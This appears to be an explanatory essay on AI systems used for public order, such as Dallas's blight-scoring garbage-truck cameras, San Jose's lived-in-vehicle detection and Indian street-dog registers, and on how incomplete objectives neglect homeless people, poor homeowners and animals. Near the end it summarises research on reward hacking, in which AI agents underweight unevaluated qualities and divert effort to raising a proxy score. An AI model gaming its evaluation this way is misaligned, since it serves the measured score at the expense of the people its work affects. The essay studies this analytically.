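# Whose interests are left out when AI is used to keep public order

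## Public order as a goal, and the people and animals it touches

In the daily running of a city, public order is the condition of shared places such as streets, pavements, parks, stations and bus stops. City governments usually want these places to be clean, safe and passable, and to draw few complaints. Police, sanitation crews, park staff and animal-control officers each look after part of this. Cities have begun to give them AI systems that find litter, neglected houses, tents, lived-in vehicles and stray animals, and that help decide where to send the next crew or officer.

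People disagree about what order requires. Thacher's *Order Maintenance Policing* lists complaints to the police about street musicians, skateboarders, families drinking beer on the beach, businesses dumping rubbish in the gutter and homeless men asleep on bus stop benches. Some of these people are exercising rights that no one may take from them, and some are crowding others out. Thacher therefore describes the police task as "defining and regulating the fair use of public spaces", so somebody has to judge whose use gives way.

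### Who wants order

Some vulnerable people also want public order. In September 2022, nine people with mobility or visual disabilities and one caretaker sued the City of Portland, Oregon, because tents and debris blocked the pavements they needed. The settlement, which runs until June 2028, requires the city to keep a campsite reporting system and give high priority to removing campsites that obstruct the pavement, but it sets no deadline and does not require the removal of any particular campsite. In Pune, India, some residents want animals cleared from a spot where neighbours feed stray dogs and cats. Hindustan Times' *Lulla Nagar hsg society, animal lovers spar over feeding spot* (2026) gives their reason as the safety of children and older people.

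Fear of disorder also most affects people who cannot leave. In *Broken Windows*, a magazine essay that shaped American policing for decades, Kelling and Wilson (1982) defended elderly people against the charge that they exaggerate their danger. Criminals attack the elderly less often than they attack the young, but partly because the elderly stay behind locked doors. The essay also reports that the most frightened tenants in Boston's public housing lived in the buildings with the most disorder, not the most crime.

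In the summer of 2020, when American protesters were calling on cities to defund the police, a Gallup poll found that 61% of Black adults wanted the police to spend as much time in their area as they already did, while 20% wanted more and 19% less (The Washington Times, 2020). Black adults were also less confident than other Americans that an officer would treat them with courtesy. So people can want police patrols and still distrust the police, and a count of requests for more police would miss that distrust.

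### Policing, sweeps and animal control

Order-maintenance policing targets minor disorder, such as public drinking or litter, partly in the hope of preventing serious crime. Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024) distinguish two main forms in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*. In the first, officers work with residents and other agencies to change a troubled place, and arrest people only as part of that work. In the second, aggressive order maintenance, they rely on stops, court summonses and arrests for minor offences. New York is the best-known case of the aggressive form. Between 1993 and 2013 its rate of arrests for minor offences rose from 2,482 to 3,843 per 100,000 residents. In 2011 its officers stopped pedestrians more than 680,000 times, with racial disparities that several analyses found excessive. Order maintenance was also common elsewhere in the US. In a 2008 survey cited in the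 National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018), between 56% and 77% of responding agencies, depending on the type of crime, used it at the small places where crime concentrated. Police have long abused such powers. Thacher recounts that they used vagrancy laws to drive out tramps, to harass labour organisers and, after the Civil War, to press free Black people into exploitative labour contracts.

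A sweep is the clearance of a homeless encampment by public authorities. Officials also call it an abatement, and researchers sometimes call it involuntary displacement. Sweeps could affect many people in the United States. The federal count for one night in January 2025 found 745,652 homeless people, 266,320 of them living on the street, according to CC News' *HUD Releases 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report to Congress* (2026). *Encampment sweeps and persistent homelessness among unhoused people who use drugs* followed a group of such people in Vancouver, where city engineering workers and park rangers carried out sweeps, as well as police. One in four participants reported that these officials had confiscated their belongings. In 2024, the US Supreme Court expanded cities' legal power when it held in Grants Pass v. Johnson that enforcing a ban on public camping is not cruel and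 unusual punishment. More than 350 cities and 14 states have since adopted tougher measures, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *2 years after Grants Pass, 14 states, 350 cities have tougher laws* (2026). Georgia and Oklahoma now let property owners seek compensation from a local government that fails to enforce its camping laws, so an owner's complaint there can cost the city money.

Police once handled animal control too, and Boston's early officers rounded up strays as well as arresting drunks and directing traffic. Today municipal authorities may catch animals and move, shelter, kill or sterilise them. In the largest recent case, India's Supreme Court on 11 August 2025 directed authorities in Delhi and the surrounding region to capture up to 2.5 million street dogs within eight weeks and take them to shelters that, according to the University of Oxford's *India's urban coexistence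 crisis with 60 million street-dogs*, did not exist. The advocacy group Humane World for Animals, which published *How building community trust is saving street dogs*, opposes roundups and culling. It promotes sterilisation with rabies vaccination, after which workers usually release each dog where they caught it. Supporters of either approach have to show a city that it works, and complaints are a convenient measure. Free Press Journal's *Higher Sterilisation Coverage & Community Engagement Can Help Reduce Human-Dog Conflict* reports the group's finding that complaints fell in Vadodara and Lucknow once sterilisation coverage passed 80%. That is good news for residents, but a complaint count does not measure how many people were bitten or how the dogs fared.

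### The broken windows argument

Much of the case for policing minor disorder goes back to a foot patrol programme in New Jersey. In the 1970s the state paid for officers in 28 cities to patrol on foot instead of by car. An evaluation, carried out chiefly in Newark, found that foot patrol had not reduced crime, but residents felt safer and thought better of the police. Kelling and Wilson argued that the residents had good reason to feel safer. People fear being bothered by drunks, beggars, rowdy teenagers and other unpredictable people as well as being attacked by strangers, they wrote, and the officers on foot had brought such encounters under control.

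The essay then describes how disorder can lead to serious crime. An owner abandons a building, weeds grow, and someone smashes a window. Nobody repairs it, and passers-by take this as a sign that no one cares and that they can break more windows without consequence. Adults stop scolding unruly children. Families move out, teenagers gather outside the shop and refuse to leave, and people drink on the pavement. Residents conclude that crime is rising, whether or not it is, so they go out less and avoid each other's eyes. As they withdraw, they exert less informal control over the street. Kelling and Wilson argue that by this point serious crime is more likely, though not inevitable, because a robber may reason that people who put up with an aggressive beggar will not call the police about a mugging either.

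Their experimental support was thin. In 1969 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo left one car without licence plates in the Bronx and another in Palo Alto, California. Vandals attacked the Bronx car within ten minutes. The Palo Alto car stood untouched for more than a week, until Zimbardo hit it with a sledgehammer. Passers-by then wrecked it within hours. The experiment used only two cars and concerned only vandalism. A later Dutch experiment, which Thacher describes, was better controlled. Researchers left an envelope with a visible five-euro note sticking out of a mailbox. A quarter of passers-by stole it when there was litter or graffiti around, compared with an eighth when the place was clean. Critics replied that petty theft from a mailbox is a poor guide to violence in a troubled neighbourhood.

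Studies of whole neighbourhoods have not settled the matter. Braga and colleagues find considerable support for the link between disorder and fear, and mixed evidence for the step from disorder to serious crime. The two occur together almost everywhere, but a well-known study of Chicago streets found that most of the connection vanished once the researchers allowed for poverty, racial composition and the willingness of neighbours to act together. Robbery was the exception. (Whether *policing* disorder lowers crime is a separate matter, and there the trials suggest that the method counts.)

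The essay also makes a moral argument, which is harder to dismiss. Kelling and Wilson concede that arresting a single drunk who has harmed nobody seems unjust, but argue that ignoring a hundred vagrants may destroy a community. Thacher agrees that small acts add up, but he doesn't accept preventing later crime as the reason to police them. He notes that courts do not hold film-makers liable for copycat crimes, and argues that if police could stop anyone whose conduct made a later offence more likely, their power would have no principled limit. He bases the case for order on fairness instead. One dropped wrapper does no damage, but a park is ruined if everyone drops them, so everyone owes the same restraint. But whether a rule is fair also depends on what people have at home. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Thacher cites, pointed out in 1991 that someone with no private space must sleep,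 wash and cook in public or not at all. A ban on sleeping in the park barely affects people with homes, but it can leave homeless people with nowhere to sleep.

Kelling and Wilson also saw a danger that the police could become "the agents of neighborhood bigotry". Kelling had walked the beat in Newark with an officer they call Kelly, who enforced rules he had worked out with the street's "regulars". Drunks could sit on the stoops but not lie down, and drinkers had to keep their bottles in paper bags. If a stranger loitered, Kelly asked him his business and sent him away if the answer was unsatisfactory. Strangers had no part in making these rules, and in another neighbourhood the residents might define a stranger by skin colour. On how a city can prevent this, Kelling and Wilson write, "We can offer no wholly satisfactory answer to this important question." They put their hope in selecting,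 training and supervising officers so that they understand their job is to regulate behaviour, not to keep a neighbourhood racially pure. Software that ranks streets for a crew does not get this training, so somebody must write any such limit into it.

### Objective, proxy, weight and constraint

Kelling and Wilson called order "an inherently ambiguous term", but said that people in a given community recognised it when they saw it. A computer has to measure order by something it can count. Suppose that four people live in tents beside a bus stop, and a stray dog sleeps near them. The city has one free crew, twelve open complaints about the tents, and three about a broken kerb round the corner that wheelchair users cannot get over.

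The city wants two streets that everybody can use. It has no way to measure that, so it counts open complaints and buys a system that sends the crew wherever the count will fall most. The number of open complaints is the *objective*, the quantity that the system is built to raise or lower. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the city wants. The system sends the crew to the tents because that will close twelve complaints instead of three.

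A *weight* is a number that sets how much one interest counts against another. If the city decides that moving a person who has nowhere to go counts as much as five complaints, clearing the tents does harm equal to twenty complaints and resolves only twelve, so the crew mends the kerb instead. With a weight of two, the harm falls to eight, the net gain is four, and the crew goes back to the tents. Leaving the four people out of the calculation has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. A *constraint* is a limit that the system may not cross, however much its objective would gain. For example, if crews may not move anyone who has not been offered a bed, no number of complaints can override that rule.

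The dog has not come into the sum at any point.

Proxies can also fail the people whom order is supposed to serve. Kelling and Wilson complained in 1982 that police departments assigned officers by crime rates or by calls for service, although most people do not call the police when they are merely frightened or annoyed. They added that crime statistics measure the losses of individuals but not those of a community.

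### Five groups, two of which lack a voice in different ways

The decisions of such a system touch five groups:

- The agency that buys the system, which sets the objective and pays the bill.
- Residents who complain. Their reports become the system's data, and often its measure of success.
- Residents who do not complain: the older woman behind her locked door, the tenant who gave up calling years ago, and also the neighbour who does not mind the tents.
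- People subject to the system's decisions, whom officers stop, fine or move on, or whose house an inspector cites for its weeds.
- Animals, chiefly street dogs and cats.

One person can belong to several of these groups. For example, a man in a tent may report the rubbish that others dump beside it. But most people in the fourth group are affected non-users, as are many silent residents and all animals. The system's decisions affect them, but they don't commission it, use it or supply its goals.

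Homeless people can state their case, sometimes very effectively. Those in Grants Pass, Oregon, sued over the town's camping ordinance and won before a federal judge, then 2–1 on appeal. The full appeals court let that ruling stand by 14 votes to 13, as the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules cities may enforce laws against homeless encampments* (2024) recounts, before the Supreme Court decided for the city. But homeless people are seldom asked before a camp is cleared. Someone else files the complaint, an office schedules the crew, and the people in the tents learn of it when the crew arrives or shortly before. In the Vancouver study, 98% of those whom the authorities had forced to move received no offer of housing at the time.

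A dog has interests, at least in food and in freedom from pain, but it cannot make a claim, so its interests enter a dispute only when a person speaks for them. The India Forum's *The Community Dog and Competing Visions of the Indian City* (2026) describes a woman in Delhi who feeds street dogs at dawn, knows each by name and hides one dog's medicine in a piece of bread. Another resident demands to know why she is encouraging them to stay. Only she speaks for the dogs in that quarrel, and she may be mistaken about what is good for them. A city that has overlooked its homeless residents can start by asking them about their interests, but for the dogs it would have to find evidence of how they live and then decide whom to trust to interpret it.

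### Where neglect comes from

A system may serve some of these groups at the expense of others because of its goal, its data or a deliberate choice. At the bus stop the cause was the goal, which would have left out the four people's interests even if every complaint were honest and the record complete. If the city had aimed for streets that everyone can use, but learned about them only from people who report problems, the cause would have been the data. Sometimes officials know who will be harmed and choose to go ahead. Advocates for the homeless in Grants Pass said that the town's aim was to "banish" them. For a buyer with that aim, a system that clears tents quickly is working as intended.

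A designer can rewrite a goal and an auditor can look for missing data, but neither can do much about a purpose that the buyer is open about and the law permits. Whether the problem lies in the goal, the data or the purpose, people on the street see a crew arrive and take down the tents.

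## Find out what the system detects, scores and reports

Cities seldom publish the objective of such a system as a formula, but an auditor can work it out from what the software detects, how it scores each detection, the order in which staff see the results, and the figures officials later present as evidence of success. What the software detects matters most, because the system can't score or rank anything else. If the software at the bus stop recognises tents and rubbish but not broken kerbs, a broken kerb never enters the queue, however much weight the system gives to wheelchair users.

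Dallas, Texas, is a good place to try this because its officials explained their system to the city council before they launched it in 2026, and the television station NBC 5 later obtained the city's records of what the software had flagged.

### From a photograph to a citation

According to *Garbage trucks analyze thousands of homes with AI-powered cameras* (DeGeurin, 2026), the Dallas council approved a three-year contract in December 2025, worth an estimated $2.556 million, with City Detect, an Alabama company with cameras on city vehicles in at least four states. Dallas has 100 of the cameras, two on each of 50 trucks that collect brush and bulky rubbish. Testing began in April 2026.

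*Update on the Use of AI-Powered Camera Technology* (Christian and Gillespie, 2025), a briefing by the heads of the code and sanitation departments, describes how the system works. A truck drives along the route at 25 to 35 miles an hour and photographs whatever is visible from the public road. Software blurs any faces and number plates, and image-recognition software marks things such as uncut grass or a pile of old tyres. The detections appear on a map in a web portal, where staff can filter them by severity, department or district.

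The software also gives the house a "blight score" from 1, the mildest, to 4. A staff member looks at the picture and may send the owner a "courtesy notice", take other action or do nothing. If the tyres aren't removed, an inspector can eventually visit and issue a citation. The truck is due back in about 30 days.

By 1 September 2026, the software had flagged possible violations at more than 21,000 properties, and staff had sent about 1,800 notices. The number of notices then doubled within weeks, and the city had issued 57 citations by 18 September (Brown, 2026, *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*). Those citations went to 34 properties, fewer than one in 600 of those flagged, and officers had opened about 300 further cases (Grace L., 2026, *Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns*). So most flags had not yet led to anything an owner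 would see.

Courtesy notices are harder to classify. City Manager Kimberly Bizor Tolbert wrote that a courtesy notice "is not a warning or a violation", and the code department said it requires nothing of the owner. But one letter that NBC 5 examined listed "violations identified" and ended, "Please correct the violations promptly to avoid further enforcement action." Few people who receive that letter will feel free to ignore it. An auditor who recorded courtesy notices as harmless would be relying on the city's description instead of the text residents receive.

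### What the software looks for

The briefing lists eight things the software can detect: collapsing structures, boarded windows or doors, graffiti, high grass, rubbish, tyres, illegal dumping, and whether households are using the bulky-rubbish collection. Jalopnik's *Dallas Installed AI Cameras On Its Garbage Trucks That Photograph Every House* reports that the records NBC 5 obtained also include branches on lawns and problems with paint. According to TechSpot, one property got a score of 2 for the paint on its chimney, and the person concerned told the station that even a 1 would have been a little harsh. Paint is not on the briefing's list, although the analysis of "housing condition" promised in the briefing might cover it. Anyone checking such a system should therefore ask for a sample of real detections as well as the list the council saw.

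Even a plain-sounding item can contain a judgement about what counts as neglect. When Huntsville, Alabama, proposed to hire City Detect in 2025, resident Lauren Linder opposed the plan at a council meeting because she worried that the system would flag things it shouldn't, according to Axios' *AI camera proposal raises native lawn worries* (2025). Some homeowners there want to replace their lawns with native plants, which support threatened local ecosystems but can break the city's code. If the code forbids such a garden, a flag on it is accurate, and better software will only find more of them. The remedy would be to change the rule or set the software to ignore such gardens. Huntsville's mayor withdrew the proposed $972,200 contract that September after residents objected to the surveillance, according to *AI garbage truck cameras pulled from Huntsville's proposed budget* (2025), a report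 by the campaign group Ban the Cams.

City of Dallas' *Follow-Up Responses to November 17, 2025, Quality of Life, Arts and Culture* (2025), a memo to the council, states that City Detect configures the system to meet "operational needs" that the city defines. The company says it has no say in how Dallas uses the results for enforcement. By both accounts, the city is responsible for the system's goal, so the city's written specification is the document to request. How the vendor is paid is also worth checking. City Detect says it earns nothing per citation, and Dallas pays it a flat $852,000 a year, so the company has no direct reason to seek more fines.

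### Which properties staff see first

Dallas assured its council that there would be "a human in the loop for all actions", which is a safeguard against software that fines people by itself. But *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this doesn't establish who chose a property for attention or which others had to wait. City officials told NBC 5 that reviewers use the scores to decide which photographs to examine. *Dallas to deploy AI enabled cameras on sanitation vehicles for code enforcement*, from the trade site Kurrant, reports that the city planned no extra staff for the programme. With more than 21,000 flagged properties and a fixed number of officers, the city may never review a property with a low score.

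In its press release *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025), the City of Dallas promised that inspectors would be able to concentrate on the "highest-impact locations". In practice, a property's impact depends on a score for how it looks from the road. City officials say the cameras cannot see over fences. The cameras also cannot photograph a broken boiler or a damp bedroom. A tenant with those problems gains nothing from the monthly scan and may wait longer if officers spend their time on lawns.

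Some ranking is unavoidable, and severity is a sensible but incomplete basis for it. At a council briefing in August 2025, officials discussed focusing on properties that scored 3 or 4 and perhaps sending educational notices to the rest, so that a collapsing porch would come before a peeling chimney. But the score describes only the building, so two identical porches get the same score even if one belongs to a company with dozens of rented houses and the other to a pensioner who cannot pay a builder.

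Errors matter less here because staff look at the picture before they act. Kurrant reports that a four-day pilot in Dallas flagged more than 3,000 possible violations with about 95% accuracy. If one flag in twenty were wrong, roughly 1,050 of the 21,000 flagged properties would be mistakes, and a reviewer could catch many of them at a glance. A reviewer is much less likely to catch a dangerous building that the software missed, because it isn't among the detections. According to the city's memo, the company trained the software on varied neighbourhoods, building styles and weather to avoid biased results. This is good practice, but finding out whether it worked requires comparing error rates between neighbourhoods.

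### The case for the cameras

Stephen Goldsmith, a former prosecutor and mayor, argues for these tools in Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*. He took from the broken windows essay that speed matters. Dumped tyres attract more tyres, and a vacant plot turns into a dump while the city does its paperwork. A neighbour who calls about a collapsing porch wants it mended and cares little whether the owner is punished. If nobody mends it, the neighbours stop calling and the city loses the reports it relied on.

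Cameras on a regular route do not depend on those calls. They pass the house of the tenant who gave up on the city years ago as often as that of the resident who rings every week. This is the strongest point in their favour, because complaint data leave some streets out. (Why they do is a subject for a later section.)

The cameras also make inspection far cheaper. Cleveland, Ohio, which has about 18,000 vacant lots, mounted two City Detect cameras on a city car in 2025. By May 2026 the car had surveyed about 158,000 parcels of land. Elizabeth Crowe, the city's chief innovation officer, says the work would once have taken 40 officers six months. In Dallas, the chief data officer, Brita Andercheck, recalls that her team at first worried the city wouldn't have enough officers to examine all the extra violations the cameras found. The city decided to rely on letters to owners. Andercheck says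 about 80% of owners fix the problem after receiving one, so most cases need neither a fine nor a court.

The Cleveland figure shows that the city can now inspect its streets cheaply, but not that it repaired more porches. The 80% figure comes closer to measuring what residents want. If it holds for the first 3,700 letters from Dallas, about 2,960 owners fixed the problem, some at a cost they could barely afford, and about 740 did not. Those 740 would include landlords who throw letters away and people who have no money for a new roof, and their houses may look much the same in the camera's pictures.

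### What the city counts as success

Goldsmith wants cities to measure success by "the porch repaired, not the ticket written". Dallas has also set a goal of sending about 5,200 courtesy notices a year, TechSpot reports. Staff can meet that goal by writing to everyone with long grass, which is easy to photograph and quick to confirm, while a dangerous porch that needs an inspector goes unrepaired. By mid-September, about five months after testing began, they had sent about 70% of a year's notices. That could mean that the cameras are working well or that letters are easy to send, and the city would have to count repairs to know which.

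Other figures the city publishes also describe work done. For the financial year 2024–25, before the cameras were in use, the City of Dallas's *Nuisance Abatement* lists 14 homeless encampments cleaned, 28.6 tons of litter removed from encampments, and an average of 0.4 days to remove illegal dumping. The removal time is useful to anyone who lives beside a dumping site. But the number of encampments cleaned goes up by one whether the people in the camp moved into flats or under another bridge, so a manager who wanted to improve that figure would have no reason to ask where they went.

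NBC 5 mapped the camera detections and found them clustered in the poorer southern part of the city. Corning (2026), in *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods*, reports the station's finding that citations fell disproportionately on homeowners who may be unable to afford repairs. The trucks are supposed to cover the whole city, so the most likely explanation is that more houses there need work, although uneven errors could add to it. If so, the system neglects these homeowners because of its goal, since even a complete and accurate search for worn-out houses would result in most letters going to people who could not afford to maintain them.

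Residents of the same neighbourhoods also have the most to gain if the city clears dumped rubbish sooner. Gizmodo's *Big Brother on Wheels* and TechSpot report between them that Chad West, a council member, warned that the programme could become "a tax on the poor" but accepts that the cameras are useful for finding illegal dumping sites. He is right to separate the two uses, because the person who dumped the tyres is often not the one who lives beside them. Clearing the site helps residents, whereas a citation for peeling paint costs them money. West proposed to end the funding, then shelved the proposal after the city manager agreed to a hearing in December 2026 on how the cameras affect families and who can see the images. Some residents also fear for the Bottom, a historic Black neighbourhood, if enforcement becomes stricter. City officials deny that the programme has any such purpose.

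Dallas already has one way to treat the pensioner and the landlord differently. According to the International Code Council, a programme called Code Cares has given free help to elderly, disabled and low-income residents who could not deal with code problems themselves. The city could offer that help in the first letter, before any citation, and report how many flagged households received it. This would change the system's objective without changing the cameras.

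### San Jose's search for lived-in vehicles

The Dallas software checks the condition of a property, while San Jose, California, tried to detect whether somebody was living in a vehicle. Starting in December 2023, a city-owned car with half a dozen cameras made three trips through the south of the city, filming parked cars and recreational vehicles (RVs). Four companies then ran the footage through their own AI systems, according to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* (2024). One company's software looked for litter on the road, lines of parked RVs and out-of-place objects, such as a coffee maker on a dashboard.

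These are signs of how people manage without a house. Tami Rule, 56, had moved into an RV with her husband after a fire destroyed their flat, and they kept plastic bins of clothes and small potted plants beside it. She worried most about people gawking at footage of their belongings, but said she would not mind if it helped somebody understand what living in a camper is like.

The pilot identified lived-in RVs with about 70% accuracy and lived-in cars with only 10% to 15%. If accuracy means the share of lived-in vehicles that the software finds, it would miss about 240 of the roughly 800 lived-in RVs that the city estimated it had, and at least 85 of every 100 lived-in cars. Accuracy could also mean the share of flags that are correct, in which case at least 85 of every 100 cars flagged as homes would not be homes. A buyer needs both figures, because missed homes and false flags hurt different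 people.

Which error does more harm depends on what the city does with the list. The city's chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik, said that the pilot responded to thousands of calls a year about vehicles that appeared abandoned, and that officials wanted to know where to send outreach teams. For outreach, a false flag wastes a visit, and a missed car leaves someone without an offer of help. If the same list went to a towing company, a miss would protect the occupants, and a correct flag could do the most damage because they could lose their home. Todd Langton, who runs a homeless advocacy group, said that towing also often separates people from their documents and medication.

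San Jose officials had both uses in mind. Tawfik spoke of outreach, while Mayor Matt Mahan said the city needed to know where the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them". At Mahan's urging, the council had agreed that year to develop a ban on RVs near schools and to establish new tow-away zones. Some of the pressure came from students at one high school, who said that homeless people had broken into its buildings and left needles on lunch tables, which no school should have to put up with. The city pointed to new tiny homes and safe overnight parking, but it still didn't have enough beds for everyone on the street, and even a perfect detector would not have added any.

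Tawfik also said that his department was sharing no pilot data with the police or other local agencies. Dallas told its council that its police would have no direct access to the trash-truck images. These promises cover only one way that records could be put to a new use. City Detect may still release Dallas data when the city authorises it, and Popular AI reports that city staff told the council before the launch that the company could keep images to train its models. A contract that lists the permitted uses and requires a public vote to add another would bind a later mayor better than a promise.

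### Counting and tracking street animals in India

Indian cities are building similar records of animals. A survey in Panvel, near Mumbai, counted 19,307 dogs and 5,080 cats. Mumbai plans to track 10,000 dogs, and Lucknow is using cameras to help catch strays.

A record of a dog's identity and where it sleeps can help the dog a lot. A vaccination team needs to know which animals it has already treated, or it will catch some twice and miss others. Under sterilise-and-return, workers have to put each dog back where they found it, and a reliable record makes that easier to do and to check. Residents benefit too, because someone who has been bitten could find out whether that dog was vaccinated against rabies.

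A catching crew can use the same record to take the dog away for good. When India's Supreme Court ordered the capture of street dogs across the Delhi region in August 2025, crews could have used a vaccination register to decide where to begin, with no change to the software. This is a reason to ask, before a city photographs its first dog, what happened to the last hundred its crews caught, and whether the new system will record which dogs went back to their streets, entered a shelter or died.

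| System | What it counts | What it does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, cameras on refuse trucks | Visible defects, notices, cases and citations | Whether the owner can pay for repairs; defects indoors or behind fences |
| Cleveland, camera car | Parcels surveyed and visible problems | Problems that a camera cannot see from the street |
| San Jose, 2024 pilot | Vehicles that appear to have someone living in them | Whether the occupants get housing, or what they lose if the city tows their vehicle |
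| Panvel, animal survey | Dogs and cats | What happens to each animal afterwards |

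## Work out why an omitted interest gets worse, and when it does not

An interest left out of a system's objective may be unharmed, but it usually suffers when protecting it takes time, money or space that the system could use to score higher on that objective. A small invented example can show how this happens, and economists and computer scientists have proved more general versions.

### A hundred crew-hours

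Suppose a city has 100 crew-hours to spend on homeless camps. A sweep takes 5 hours, ends 10 complaints and forces 8 people to move. An outreach visit, in which staff find rooms for people in a camp, takes 20 hours, ends 12 complaints and houses 3 people. The city counts only complaints.

If the crew makes x sweeps and y visits, the system must maximize 10x + 12y subject to 5x + 20y ≤ 100. A sweep ends 2 complaints an hour and a visit ends 0.6, so the crew would end the most complaints by spending every hour on sweeps.

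| Plan for 100 hours | Complaints ended | Removals | People housed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sweeps | 200 | 160 | 0 |
| 12 sweeps and 2 visits | 144 | 96 | 6 |
| 5 visits | 60 | 0 | 15 |

(The 160 are removals, not people. Someone whom the crew moves on four times counts four times.)

If the crew replaces one visit with four sweeps, it spends the same 20 hours and ends 28 more complaints. It also moves people on 32 more times and leaves 3 people without a room. Those 3 lose because the hours went elsewhere, whereas the people in tents lose because of what the crew does to them. The objective doesn't reward harming people in tents, but it subtracts nothing for either harm.

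### The incomplete-objective theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when pursuing an incomplete goal leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In their model, a robot does all the work for a human. A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and the human's utility, U(s), rises with each of them. But the human can name only J of these attributes, fewer than L, in the proxy that the robot maximises.

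Increasing one attribute can also require reducing another. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C can be read as the resources a state uses minus those available. C rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value, b.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. In symbols, sₖ = bₖ for each unnamed attribute k. If an unnamed attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final. In the 100-hour example, the number of people housed ends at its floor of zero.

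The floor may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is bad. Its main condition is that for every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u, however low, a robot that keeps raising its proxy will eventually bring the human's utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, the robot can pursue some proxy to the limit without being certain to cause that loss.

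Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a version of diminishing returns is enough to produce compactness. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resources spent on it must add less to utility, and eventually almost nothing. Utility and resource use must also be sums over the separate attributes, and each attribute must always take at least some minimum of resources. Diminishing returns are plausible for complaints, since ending the two-hundredth probably matters less to a city than ending the first. The floor matters just as much. A resident who has to walk past a tidy but ugly wall has not lost much when that interest reaches its floor, but a person who loses insulin in a sweep, or a dog that the city may kill, can lose everything.

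The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of their amounts can total at most 100. The designer would do best with 5 of each, a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement maximizes those two at about 7.1 each and leaves none of the other two, for a total of about 14. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, then falls as the system keeps taking from what it doesn't count. A city that judged a system by a short pilot could therefore see only the gain.

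The model has a single human, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. The second theorem measures loss by that one human's utility, so it is of limited use to a city. If the human stands for a city government that doesn't care where the tents go, a crew clearing them counts as no loss. The first theorem is more useful here because its proof doesn't use the utility function U. It applies to anything that uses up the shared resource, whether the mayor, a man in a tent or nobody values it.

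The proposed remedies are for the robot to leave unnamed attributes unchanged, or for the human to revise the proxy at short intervals. Under the model's assumptions, doing both leads to the best state available.

### Workers with bonuses, and AI agents with scores

Economists had described much of this three decades earlier, with people in place of the robot. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took up a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. (One teacher in South Carolina, caught in 1989, had found a quicker way to raise her rating and passed her pupils the answers.)

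Whether unmeasured work suffers depends on how the tasks interact. Two tasks are substitutes when effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and complements when it makes it cheaper, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) puts the distinction. Holmstrom and Milgrom calculate the best bonus for a measured task when the employer cannot measure the other task at all. The bonus is proportional to

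B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how steeply the worker's cost of unmeasured effort climbs, and C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. When the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, sometimes below zero. When they are complements, C₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus makes sense because it also encourages the unmeasured work.

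They then consider a builder whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure, though anybody can see whether the job is finished on time. Suppose the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, and time spent on measured work leaves less for unmeasured work. The best contract of the kind they study is then a fixed wage with no bonus, because any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the builder to abandon the unmeasured work. This result depends on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and divide it as the employer asks.

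By this argument, a city should not pay a clearance crew by the tent if it thinks decent treatment of people is vital. A crew leader paid this way loses money by spending twenty minutes helping someone find their medication. Dallas pays City Detect a flat fee, which is closer to the fixed wage, but the city's yearly target for courtesy notices works more like a bonus.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI agents. Let w be the value the designer truly places on a quality, r the credit the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation rather than the designer's real values drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if an evaluated quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one had the weight (1 − λ)w. If λ is 0.8, the agent treats an unevaluated quality as worth a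 fifth of its true value. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated quality than the designer would want, and under standard assumptions puts in less.

The 100-hour example ends with nobody housed because every sweep is as productive as the last. In a real city, the crew would clear the most complained-about camp first. The twentieth sweep might end two complaints instead of ten, and an outreach visit would then be a better use of the time. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that diverts capacity to raising a proxy score, and there too each further unit of apparent achievement takes more capacity than the one before. With diminishing returns, the city would probably do too little outreach, and would do none only in the extreme case.

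If a city gives a street dog's suffering no value, w in the formula is zero, and so is (1 − λ)w for every value of λ. Even an agent that followed the city's real wishes perfectly would ignore the dog's suffering.

### Costs that fall on someone else

Economists call harm that an activity does to outsiders a negative externality. In *POTs* (short for "protective optimization technologies"), Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) use the idea to separate two things that the word "performance" tends to merge. U, the provider's utility, is what the organisation running the system gets out of it, and B, the social utility, is what the system does for people and their surroundings. A well-meaning provider tries to raise both, but it has to rely on its own estimate of B, which may leave people out.

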